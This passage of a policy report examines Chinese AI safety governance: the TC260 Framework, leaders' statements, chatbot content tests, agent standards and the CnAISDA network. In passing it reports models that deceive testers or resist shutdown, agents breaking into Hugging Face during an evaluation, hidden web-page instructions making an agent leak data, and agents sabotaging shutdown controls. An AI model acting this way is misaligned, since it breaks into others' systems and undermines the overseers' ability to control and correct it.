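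Two passages in 3.0 may make American readers doubt that the document is about safety. One makes innovation and development the "first priority", although the same sentence makes preventing risk the "starting point and end point" of governance. The first governing principle likewise promises both regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials where officials tolerate mistakes) and prompt action against risks to human survival. The other passage accuses "certain countries" of maliciously cutting the global AI supply chain with export controls, and lists the resulting shortage of chips, software and services as a safety risk.

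Version 1.0 also put innovation first and complained about export restrictions, so the presence of both passages in 2026 does not show that Chinese regulators have become less concerned about safety or more hostile to Washington. The complaint about chips is also less odd under the heading of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, than under "safety". The drafters class the cut-off of chips as an inherent risk, alongside models that deceive their testers, so a Chinese official who expresses concern about "inherent risks" may mean either.

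Three Chinese state media reports on 3.0 leave out its most alarming parts, which concern models that resist shutdown or improve themselves. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the release, kept to general statements. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report, emphasised risk grading and practical measures. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), based on a television interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, concentrated on agents. Someone who read only these reports would have thought 3.0 was about product safety. Editors may have found the omitted material too technical or too frightening for a general audience, but the articles do not show which.

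### Authors, readers and enforcement

The acknowledgements in version 2.0 of the Framework show whose views the drafters sought. Sheehan and Singer found that they include influential government-linked technical institutes, along with research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Companies that must comply with the resulting standards have obvious reasons to want mild ones, so the Framework is better read as a text that regulators and industry could both accept than as the CAC's unfiltered opinion.

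CNCERT organised the drafting of 2.0. For 3.0, Xinhua instead names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, but its list is open-ended, so CNCERT may have taken part again. CNCERT also works under the CAC, according to Sheehan and Singer, so the change does not indicate that the regulator took closer control of the drafting.

In CNR's report, officials from the Academy and the Support Centre gave rather different impressions of AI testing in China. Li Yangchun of the Academy described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the Support Centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Wang's remark deserves more weight, since an official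 gains little by publicising a gap in the system he helps to run. It also shows that TC260 can recommend a test in the Framework that few people in China are yet equipped to carry out.

The Framework is not binding, though Wen told his interviewer that regulators might use it as a benchmark when supervising AI products. An official document can show that regulators have considered a danger, but not that they have ever delayed a launch or penalised a company because of it.

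The intended audience is harder to judge for 3.0 than for 2.0. Sheehan and Singer took the release of 2.0 at an annual cybersecurity event as a sign of a domestic audience. TC260 released 3.0 at the same event, but it included a full English translation in the same volume, and Xi and Trump were due to meet within weeks. Concordia AI promised in its newsletter on the release to explain what the Framework "tells us before Xi meets Trump". The date is weak evidence of a foreign audience, because the event takes place every September, but the drafters would have known that Americans preparing for the meeting would read the text.

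### Leaders and laws

The Framework ranks well below the decisions and speeches of the Party leadership. The highest-ranking text of recent years is the decision the Party's Central Committee adopted at its Third Plenum in July 2024. It calls for establishing a supervision system for AI *anquan*, in a passage on public safety and directly after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. The decision gave officials a mandate to regulate but did not specify the danger. TC260 published version 1.0 of the Framework two months later.

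Leaders said more in the following year, though often to foreign audiences. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee who oversees science and technology, described unchecked competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. In July, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity should always control AI, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported. Xi was more practical when he addressed a domestic audience, the Politburo, in April 2025, calling for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

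The planning documents put less emphasis on AI safety. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, from October 2025, call for China to take the lead in applying AI in industry and include one sentence on improving laws, policies and ethical norms. On 28 October, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it took effect in 2017. A new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical rules and risk monitoring, and promote the use of AI in cybersecurity. AI Safety in China noted that the article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and places no duties on developers.

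Xi went further in July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference for the first time. He called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection is favourable, but the quotation is clear enough. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech wrote that Xi had raised a similar alarm about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January, but that the July speech was his first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular.

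Phrases move between Xi's speeches and the Framework. In his 2026 speech, Xi repeated his April 2025 formula about monitoring, warning and emergency response, adding "laws and regulations" at the front. Two months later it appeared almost word for word in the Framework's fifth principle, which ends with the demand that AI always remain under human control. Other wording seems to have passed from the Framework to Xi. According to Wen, "derivative" risks entered the Framework with version 2.0, and in July 2026 Xi spoke of "inherent" and "derivative" risks together.

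Either the standards committee and Xi's speechwriters read each other's work, or they rely on the same advisers. Both possibilities suggest that the technical drafters are close to the leadership, but in neither case is the fifth principle of 3.0 independent confirmation of Xi's concern. Officials in Beijing repeat a leader's phrases because he is the leader, whether or not they agree with them.

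The DigiChina contributor thought Xi's mention of inherent risks might signal worry about flaws in the design of models. But the contributor doubted that Chinese leaders share the international AI safety community's concerns about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The Framework adds to that doubt because its list of inherent risks includes made-up answers, biased data and interrupted chip supplies as well as deceptive models, so Xi could have meant any of them.

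"Controllable" is also easy to misread. AI Safety in China interpreted the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an official's 2025 essay as a hint of concern about loss of control. But in Chinese technology policy, "controllable" has for years also meant free from dependence on foreign suppliers. Xi's words about forestalling loss of control are far better evidence of that concern, though he too was speaking in front of foreign guests.

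### Texts with a narrower view

Some official and semi-official documents give the gravest risks much less attention. In a white paper on arms control published on 27 November 2025, the State Council's information office warned that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals are "increasingly prominent". But the paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention dangers from AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* points out.

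Beijing's concerns appear to extend beyond AI-assisted chemical weapons, the only kind the white paper mentions. Two months earlier, version 2.0 of the Framework had also listed nuclear, biological and missile knowledge. Concordia AI suggests that the white paper singled out chemical weapons to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently hosted with the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. If so, the wording reflects the year's diplomatic achievements. An omission from an official text is weak evidence unless there was a clear reason to include the subject or an earlier draft had included it.

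In the same month, an expert report at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report. But the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia AI concluded that experts, and not yet top political leaders, were driving the discussion of extreme risks there. That judgment may already be out of date, because Xi himself raised loss of control at the conference in Shanghai eight months later.

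The most informative of these more measured documents is a 58-page report on AI safety that CAICT released on 24 November 2025. Version 2.0 of the Framework covered nearly thirty risks without making clear which mattered most to the Party. CAICT proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Dangers that are severe, likely and already present in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, ranks as "medium-low". CAICT judged the potential harm very high but the near-term likelihood low and the technology immature, and it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

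The method partly explains that ranking. Any scheme that lowers a danger's rank because it is unlikely to occur soon, and again because the technology is immature, will place an unprecedented catastrophe below everyday failures, even if its designers are quite worried about the catastrophe. CAICT did list resistance to alignment and the emergence of self-awareness as "frontier risks". Surprisingly, it left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, although its president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of those risks.

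The ranking is still hard to reconcile with version 3.0, which describes models evading human control as a present problem. The two bodies may disagree, since CAICT answers to the MIIT, which promotes the industry, and TC260 answers to the CAC. Or the difference may be due to timing, since CAICT was writing eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. CAICT's next ranking will help show which explanation is right. If it moves loss of control up the list, the events of 2026 probably changed minds at the MIIT as well. If not, the case for a disagreement between the two bureaucracies becomes much stronger.

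## Technical standards as evidence

A technical standard usually has to specify what a company must test, how often, and what result counts as a pass, whereas a framework can name a danger without requiring anyone to measure it. Standards are therefore better evidence than the Framework of what Chinese regulators want from companies today, but a poor guide to what those regulators fear in the longer run.

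### From research report to filing

A Chinese standard may begin as a research report. In the preface to a March 2026 report on AI in factory robots, the standards committee TC260 explains that such reports survey the risks in a field and serve as a reference for people writing national standards. The reports name their authors and the institutions behind them. Observers can use them to see which problems the committee has noticed, but a report does not commit anyone to writing a standard.

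An organisation then proposes a standard to one of TC260's working groups, whose meetings outsiders seldom see. SESEC, the European project that follows Chinese standards, attended a week of these meetings in Zhuhai in spring 2026. The agenda it published (SESEC, 2026) lists proposals that have no public draft, and *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (SESEC, 2026) describes the arguments over some of them.

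The next step is project approval by the national standards agency. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice dated 27 June, approved work on 29 mandatory standards. The first is on the security of AI agents, and the rest cover products such as heated tobacco, woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs. The notice lists each project's plan number, deadline, responsible ministry and drafting organisations, but not the requirements the standard will contain.

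Most outsiders first see China's AI standards when the drafters release a text for public comment. China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) reports that a draft on grading AI applications by security risk reached this stage in July 2026.

Publication can be slow. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the generative AI standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025. TC260 posted it on its website on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 November. The preface lists 41 drafting organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Researchers can cross-check such lists against other records. For example, China Media Project found that ten of the 17 companies that signed a voluntary safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the standard.

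The last stage, when officials use the standard to judge a filing, is the hardest to observe because companies send their assessments to the regulator. It is also when a voluntary document becomes binding in practice. The predecessor of GB/T 45654-2025, a technical document numbered TC260-003, was not a national standard, but it supported the binding 2023 measures on generative AI. In it, TC260 told companies to assess themselves by the document's methods when they filed, and to submit the report. The company's legal representative had to sign, along with the people responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal side. A company could report that it did not meet a clause if it explained why and either proved that another measure worked as well or described how it would comply later.

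### What a chatbot has to score

TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 use the same 31 risks, the same minimum numbers of questions and the same pass marks. The company must write at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two categories below and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The question bank must hold at least 2,000, so the company may divide the remaining 870 among the risks as it likes.

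| Category | Risks | Minimum questions | Share of a 2,000-question bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 | 7% |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 | 2% |
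| Any of the 31 risks, at the company's choice | – | 870 | 43.5% |

Political content therefore makes up at least a fifth of the bank if the whole "core values" category counts as political, and could make up 63.5 percent if the company also used all its free questions there. But the category also covers pornography, ethnic hatred and the promotion of terrorism, which many democracies restrict too. Only three of its eight risks are plainly political: subverting state power, harming the nation's security, interests or image, and separatism or threats to unity and stability. These three require 150 questions, or 7.5 percent of the smallest bank. The true share is probably higher, because the other headings can be interpreted broadly. According to China Media Project, a set of sample questions treats academic research and public artworks as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism".

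The list of banned keywords that each company must keep is a clearer sign of priorities. It must include at least 200 keywords for each "core values" risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the other categories have no minimum.

To score a model, testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank. The pass mark is 90 percent, so a model can give up to 100 bad answers in 1,000 and pass. Suppose a company writes the smallest permitted bank and assigns none of the questions it can allocate freely to "core values". About 200 of the 1,000 questions would then fall in that category, and a model could fail half of them and still pass if its other answers were acceptable. About 75 would be political questions on the narrower count, and a model could fail all of those and still score 92.5 percent if it answered the rest acceptably.

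The standard also tests refusals, which makes it less lenient than that result suggests. Testers draw at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them, or 285 out of 300. In the smallest version of this bank, about 36 of the 300 would concern the three plainly political risks. A model that answered all 36 would fail, because it would refuse at most 264 questions, or 88 percent.

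A company also cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. Another bank contains questions the model must answer, with at least 20 each on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. The rules encourage answers like the boilerplate about Uyghur culture that Colville received from two Chinese models, which is not a refusal and contains nothing the authorities forbid.

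The standard does not require any questions on dangerous abilities. Its list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception by AI systems or loss of control. A company could include a question about nerve gas under "other content prohibited by laws" or danger to someone's physical health, but it does not have to. A pass mark of 90 percent would make little sense for such questions, because even one working recipe for a nerve agent would be unacceptable. The test also measures what a model writes rather than what it can do, so a model that passes may still have dangerous knowledge that a user could reach by removing its safeguards.

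American policy writers use these numbers but sometimes get them wrong. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe TC260-003 as the rule in force, although the national standard based on it had taken effect six months earlier. They also write that companies must sample 4,000 items from any training corpus and drop it as a source if more than 5 percent are illegal or negative. This combines two separate requirements. The 5 percent limit applies to each source, while the 4,000 items come from the whole body of training data, of which at least 96 percent must be clean. The error does not affect their main point, that the rules keep politically unwelcome material out of Chinese models.

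### What the drafters took out

The final text of TC260-003 included a sentence about deceptive AI and biological weapons. In that sentence, TC260 also told companies to be cautious about systems that might copy or modify themselves and to watch for the use of AI to write malware. The drafters of the national standard left the sentence out of their first draft and did not restore it in 2025.

The deletion changed very little in practice, so it is weak evidence of a retreat. The deleted sentence was in Chapter 4 of the document, and the assessment that companies had to submit covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so no company ever had to report on deception or weapons.

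Several other deletions affected companies more. TC260-003 required anyone building on another company's foundation model (a general model that others adapt) to choose one that had been through filing. It called for companies to assess whether their supply of chips and software would last, and it banned training on information that the Chinese authorities had blocked. It also said that a company should act against users, for instance by suspending them, after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. GB/T 45654-2025 drops the first three rules and lets each company set the threshold for suspension. It adds regular checks for backdoors, rules for models that run on a user's own device, and about 25 pages of test procedures.

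Throughout these revisions, the drafters kept the numbers in the content tests unchanged but dropped several duties that were vague, expensive or both. That pattern suggests what the regulator considers essential in a chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence of which dangers the regulator no longer worries about. The drafters removed the clause on chip supplies from the standard in 2025, yet TC260 lists interrupted chip supplies as a risk in version 3.0 of the Framework. Similarly, version 2.0 made loss of control a governing principle less than five months after officials issued a standard that did not mention it.

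### The working group

Until 2026 TC260 handled AI mainly in a group for emerging technologies, which also covered quantum computing. On 20 March it announced a working group for AI alone, known as WG9, and invited organisations to join, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*. Its chairman is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China lists the four vice-chairs:

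- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT
- Wei Kai of CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a government cybersecurity body

All four come from state bodies that test technology or respond to incidents. The group is therefore well placed to write requirements that officials can check, and it probably sees AI risk partly as an extension of cybersecurity. Wei's seat gives an MIIT institute a say in a committee that the CAC guides. The group also has some continuity with the older content tests, since a Zhang Zhen is listed among the main drafters of both TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025. This is probably the same person, because CNCERT helped write both.

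At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou, its chairman, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. His speech does not commit the group to anything, and the six priorities that TC260 published on 4 April were more ordinary: grading AI applications by risk, assessing the maturity of organisations' security, AI companions, agents, guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. Guardrails could include measures against loss of control, but the list does not give details.

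SESEC reported that the group had 89 members by April, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. American companies can presumably see proposals well before the public does. AI Safety in China disclosed that Concordia AI has also joined, so Concordia now reports on WG9 as a participant. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the second meeting, in Shanghai in May, and discussed 16 proposed national standards.

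### How agents reached a mandatory standard

Agent safety is the best example of how a single concern moves through the system. It became urgent in early 2026, when the agent program OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. The MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published advice titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a joke about the program's lobster mascot. AI Safety in China, which traced this sequence, noted that work on agent standards had begun before OpenClaw but predicted that the episode would speed it up.

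TC260's 90-page research report on agents followed in the spring. It sorts the risks by what an agent does: perceiving, planning, remembering and acting. Most of the 11 threats are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The remedies include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which AI Safety in China took as a sign of some concern about losing control. Six of the eight standards the report proposes are priorities for the next one to two years. They cover, among other subjects, a general security framework, testing, the security of connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the grading of agent applications. Concordia AI's analysts expected the framework to come first because it was at the top of the list.

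The CAC was already planning a stronger measure, a mandatory standard on agents. WG9 discussed the proposal at the Zhuhai meetings, which ended on 3 April, and China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company, was leading the drafting. According to SESEC, the standard would cover an agent's identity, its permissions, its use of tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, record-keeping and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that nobody had clearly defined an agent, that the technology was immature and that binding rules might hold back innovation. A separate proposal on how agents handle data would require two people to verify some high-impact operations, for example in critical infrastructure.

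Despite the objections, the Standardization Administration of China approved the mandatory standard project within three months and gave the drafters 18 months, which puts the deadline in late December 2027. It also ordered an English translation, which it did for none of the other 28 standards in the notice, so the CAC evidently wants foreigners to read it.

According to an article that Xinhua republished from a telecoms newspaper, the standard will provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. The article partly reads as publicity for China Mobile, but its account of what a mandatory standard is for is plausible. It also indicates that the standard covers only agent products and services offered to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation run by OpenAI itself. A similar evaluation at a Chinese laboratory would apparently fall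 outside the standard, just as a model kept for internal use falls outside the filing procedure.

Other documents on agents appeared while the drafters worked. In June the authorities released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, cooperate and use tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). These standards are as much about commerce as safety. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes the aim as cutting costs and improving security so that more businesses adopt agents. On 1 July TC260 released a practice guide on deploying and using agents securely (USITO, *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*). Public comment on another guide, about interaction between agents, closed on 12 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Network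 Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*).

This is fast for a standards system, and it shows that Chinese regulators take agent security seriously. It is harder to tell whether they are also preparing for agents that resist their operators. The emergency shutdown clause is the closest the mandatory standard comes to addressing that danger, but it is easy to certify that a shutdown button works on an obedient agent. A test of whether an agent would sabotage the button would be much stronger evidence that regulators are preparing for resistance.

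### Emergencies and the MIIT's standards

TC260 had taken a similarly practical approach to emergencies in its guide to responding to AI incidents, released on 22 September 2025 and summarised by AI Safety in China. The guide divides incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels according to the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security would be at the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data one level below. Companies are supposed to prepare response teams, run drills, contain the damage and notify regulators of significant incidents.

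The guide briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks but not loss of control. Its cyberattack category mainly covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model, so an agent that broke into another company's computers would not fit it well. Still, a company that had followed the guide would already have a team and a channel to the regulator, which would be useful in an unfamiliar emergency whatever its cause.

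The MIIT has its own standards programme. In December 2024 it set up a technical committee for AI standards with a working group on safety and governance. In March 2025 the committee published a draft plan for standards on subjects including data security, interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs) and agent safety. According to Concordia AI, it aimed to finish them in two to three years. These are industry standards, which rank below national ones. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes another state-led project, a safety benchmark for large models that addresses problems such as data leaks and made-up answers.

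The two bureaucracies behind the two sets of agent standards probably compete to some extent, but their work overlaps. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the national plan for AI standards, lists the CAC's parent commission as a co-author with the ministry. TC260's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT. According to the article on Xinhua's site, China Mobile also drew on research from both committees for the mandatory agent standard. An American official who hears about a new "MIIT standard" should check whether the same people have already written a similar text for TC260.

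### Chinese standards abroad

Chinese organisations also submitted 505 proposals to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 2025, and tried to lead work on 285 international standards, according to official Chinese figures that Wong and Fedasiuk cite. Many of the proposals concerned AI and the internet, but the total is not a count of AI safety standards. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether such numbers reflect technical strength or an effort to maximise volume.

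The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, plans to complete a technical report called *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* in December 2027. Its four listed supporters, China Telecom, China Mobile, CAICT and the phone maker Vivo, are all Chinese. China Mobile is thus helping to develop an international text on testing agents while leading the drafting of China's mandatory standard, which is due the same month. A technical report is not binding, but later negotiators could use its vocabulary and list of tests. TC260 has also created a study group to compare Chinese and international standards and help prepare Chinese proposals.

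Wong and Fedasiuk's concern is mostly commercial. If other countries copied Chinese rules on training data and registration, Chinese models would already comply, while American companies would have to build special versions, submit to censorship or stay out of those markets. They want Washington to take part in these bodies rather than dismiss them. The argument is reasonable, but it is about who will write the rules. A country can promote its standards abroad to help its exporters whether or not its leaders fear the technology, so the number of Chinese proposals is weak evidence of how China's leaders see the risks.

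### Do standards predict regulation?

Sheehan and Singer expect the misuse and loss-of-control risks described in Chinese advisory documents to shape later standards and rules, but the evidence so far supports a narrower claim.

Labelling is the strongest case for using technical standards to anticipate regulation. TC260 published a practice guide on marking AI-generated content in August 2023, and by 2025 China had a mandatory national standard on the subject. Companies must now add both visible marks and hidden metadata. Anyone who read the guide in 2023 would have had a good idea of what was coming. But the guide supported binding measures on generative AI, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains. Regulators had already decided that companies must label content, and the standards bodies worked out how.

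The planned standard for AI companions became outdated when the regulation it was meant to match changed. The CAC published draft measures in December 2025, and TC260 began work on a matching mandatory standard. The final measures, issued in April 2026, were weaker in several respects, though protections for children became stronger. AI Safety in China reported that the final measures covered only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and that they replaced a requirement for a human to take over the conversation in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, with "necessary intervention measures". The standard now needs significant revision, and the working group's leaders expect approval in April 2027, according to SESEC. Anyone who used the early proposal for the standard to predict companies' duties under the final measures would have overestimated some of them.

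Standards on loss of control have moved more slowly than either. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future AI safety standards, including a guide to building guardrails against loss of control. Concordia AI could not establish whether anyone was writing the guide. TC260 listed guardrails among its priorities again in April 2026, but it had still not updated its plan to match version 2.0 of the Framework.

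Chinese standards have been good predictors of the details of rules that regulators had already decided to make. They have been much less reliable for new concerns, especially where nobody has developed a test. The guardrails guide falls into the second category until someone publishes a draft that specifies what a company must measure.

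## Mapping the institutions

Britain and the United States each have an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Since 2024 a few researchers have tried to work out which Chinese organisations do the same job. Several do parts of it, but none is known to have the right to examine a company's model before release.

### The search for a Chinese counterpart

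China had no official AI safety institute in October 2024, so Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest searched systematically for organisations there that were already doing similar work. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, they used the British and American institutes as their model and looked for three functions: technical research (including safety tests), standards, and cooperation at home and abroad.

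Elmgren and Guest read English-language reporting on Chinese AI governance and noted every organisation it named. They also searched in Chinese on Google and Sogou, a Chinese search engine, combining "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and diplomacy, then repeated the searches limited to government websites. An organisation qualified if it performed at least one of the functions and was part of the government or closely linked to it. If safety was not its main work, they wanted more than one sign of activity, such as several publications. Most university and company groups did not meet the criterion for government ties.

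Five organisations came out as the most promising partners for foreign institutes.

| Organisation | What it is | Functions it performs | Recommended topic | In CnAISDA now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Research institute under the MIIT | All three | Testing | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | All three | Research, testing and cooperation | Yes |
| TC260 | Standards committee | Standards | Standards | No |
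| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | Cooperation | Cooperation | Through Tsinghua |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed research institute | All three | Cooperation | Yes |

Elmgren and Guest left two other organisations off their list for reasons unrelated to their importance. Peng Cheng Lab supplies computing power for training advanced models, and its director has warned of severe AI accidents, but it has close links to the Chinese military. They considered the CAC undesirable because of its central role in censorship, but wrote that it would probably be the one to block a model if China ever did so over safety. Their list therefore ranks organisations by their suitability as partners for conversation, and an American official who used it to find out who makes decisions would miss the most powerful regulator.

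The method also favours organisations that publish a lot over any that test systems but publish little. Searching by name could also mislead, because in late 2024 several groups were competing to become China's official AI safety institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one.

According to an August 2025 note on IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the web summary of the study, China has since unveiled an official counterpart, CnAISDA, and most of its members were already in the study. TC260 is the only one of the five leading candidates outside CnAISDA, but two people featured on CnAISDA's website, Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, help to lead TC260's new working group on AI. BAAI has become harder for Americans to work with since March 2025, when the US government put it on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology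 to it. The listing does not forbid conversations with BAAI, but Elmgren, Guest and Scott Singer wrote in AI Frontiers that it was sure to discourage them.

### How CnAISDA came to light

Meinhardt and Webster described CnAISDA for DigiChina on 6 February 2025, five days before CnAISDA launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris. They had found its website, which said it represented China in dialogue with foreign institutes. The summit's official list of side events and a registration page both called it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. The organisers probably supplied that label, so the three pages may all reflect a single source.

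The website listed eight member institutions and ten experts, but not the experts' roles, and gave Tsinghua as the main contact. Meinhardt and Webster looked for clues about the leadership in the list of speakers at the launch, which included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and a vice president of CAICT. They also found an older website with the same Chinese name, which the Internet Archive had first saved in September 2024. That month Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a network with almost the same name. Several weeks later, experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced an institute.

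These web records omit Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became CnAISDA's main public spokesperson. She does not appear on its website, but she presented CnAISDA in Paris and in an English-language newspaper article that week.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, filled many of the gaps. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad and advise the government, and that the institute was not set up to test models. The paper is the best account available, but it is not independent of the others. Elmgren and Guest had written the IAPS study, all three wrote the AI Frontiers article, and Matt Sheehan commented on a draft of the Carnegie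 paper. Most of what English-speaking readers know about CnAISDA therefore comes from a small circle of researchers and the people they interviewed.

### Members, money and legal standing

CnAISDA's eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Tsinghua is the hub, and CnAISDA uses the university's address and telephone number.

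CCID, an industrial research body under the MIIT, stands out among these institutions because it has little connection to AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and advertises testing services for military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the "development" in CnAISDA's name. Its military work could make it an awkward partner for a foreign government, judged by the standard that ruled out Peng Cheng Lab.

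CnAISDA's people are more impressive than its structure. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. Xue advises the State Council and chaired the expert committee whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to always remain under human control. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. All three had these connections before CnAISDA existed.

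In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and still no website in Chinese. It is unknown whether any of that has changed. The fullest recent account of its work is the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), which describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and does not mention staff or funding.

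CnAISDA's legal standing is equally vague. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes it as jointly created by several research institutions, and Fu wrote that they had established it with government support. According to Concordia AI, the first official to confirm this publicly was Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Sheehan was told that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government. No public document confirms this, and it is unclear whether CnAISDA is a legal entity that could hire a tester or sign a contract with a company.

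### Why China built a network

In Sheehan's account, the immediate reason for creating a Chinese AI safety institute was the chance of an invitation to the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the Biden administration was preparing for November 2024. Foreign contacts told Chinese experts and officials that China would not be considered without its own institute. Chinese specialists who worried about AI safety pressed the government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy then competed to control it. The government settled on an association of existing organisations.

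Singer and colleagues add that a network saved the government from choosing one institution over the others and let it decide later how to regulate advanced models. The network also had precedents in Canada, France and India, which had each divided the role among existing organisations. Paul Triolo offers a broader explanation in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of reports from Shanghai by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026). He argues that Beijing often governs strategic technologies, such as semiconductors, through overlapping institutions rather than a single agency.

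These explanations are compatible, but bureaucratic rivalry best accounts for CnAISDA's weakness. If several agencies wanted to control a national institute and none of them won, none had much reason to give the compromise body money or power.

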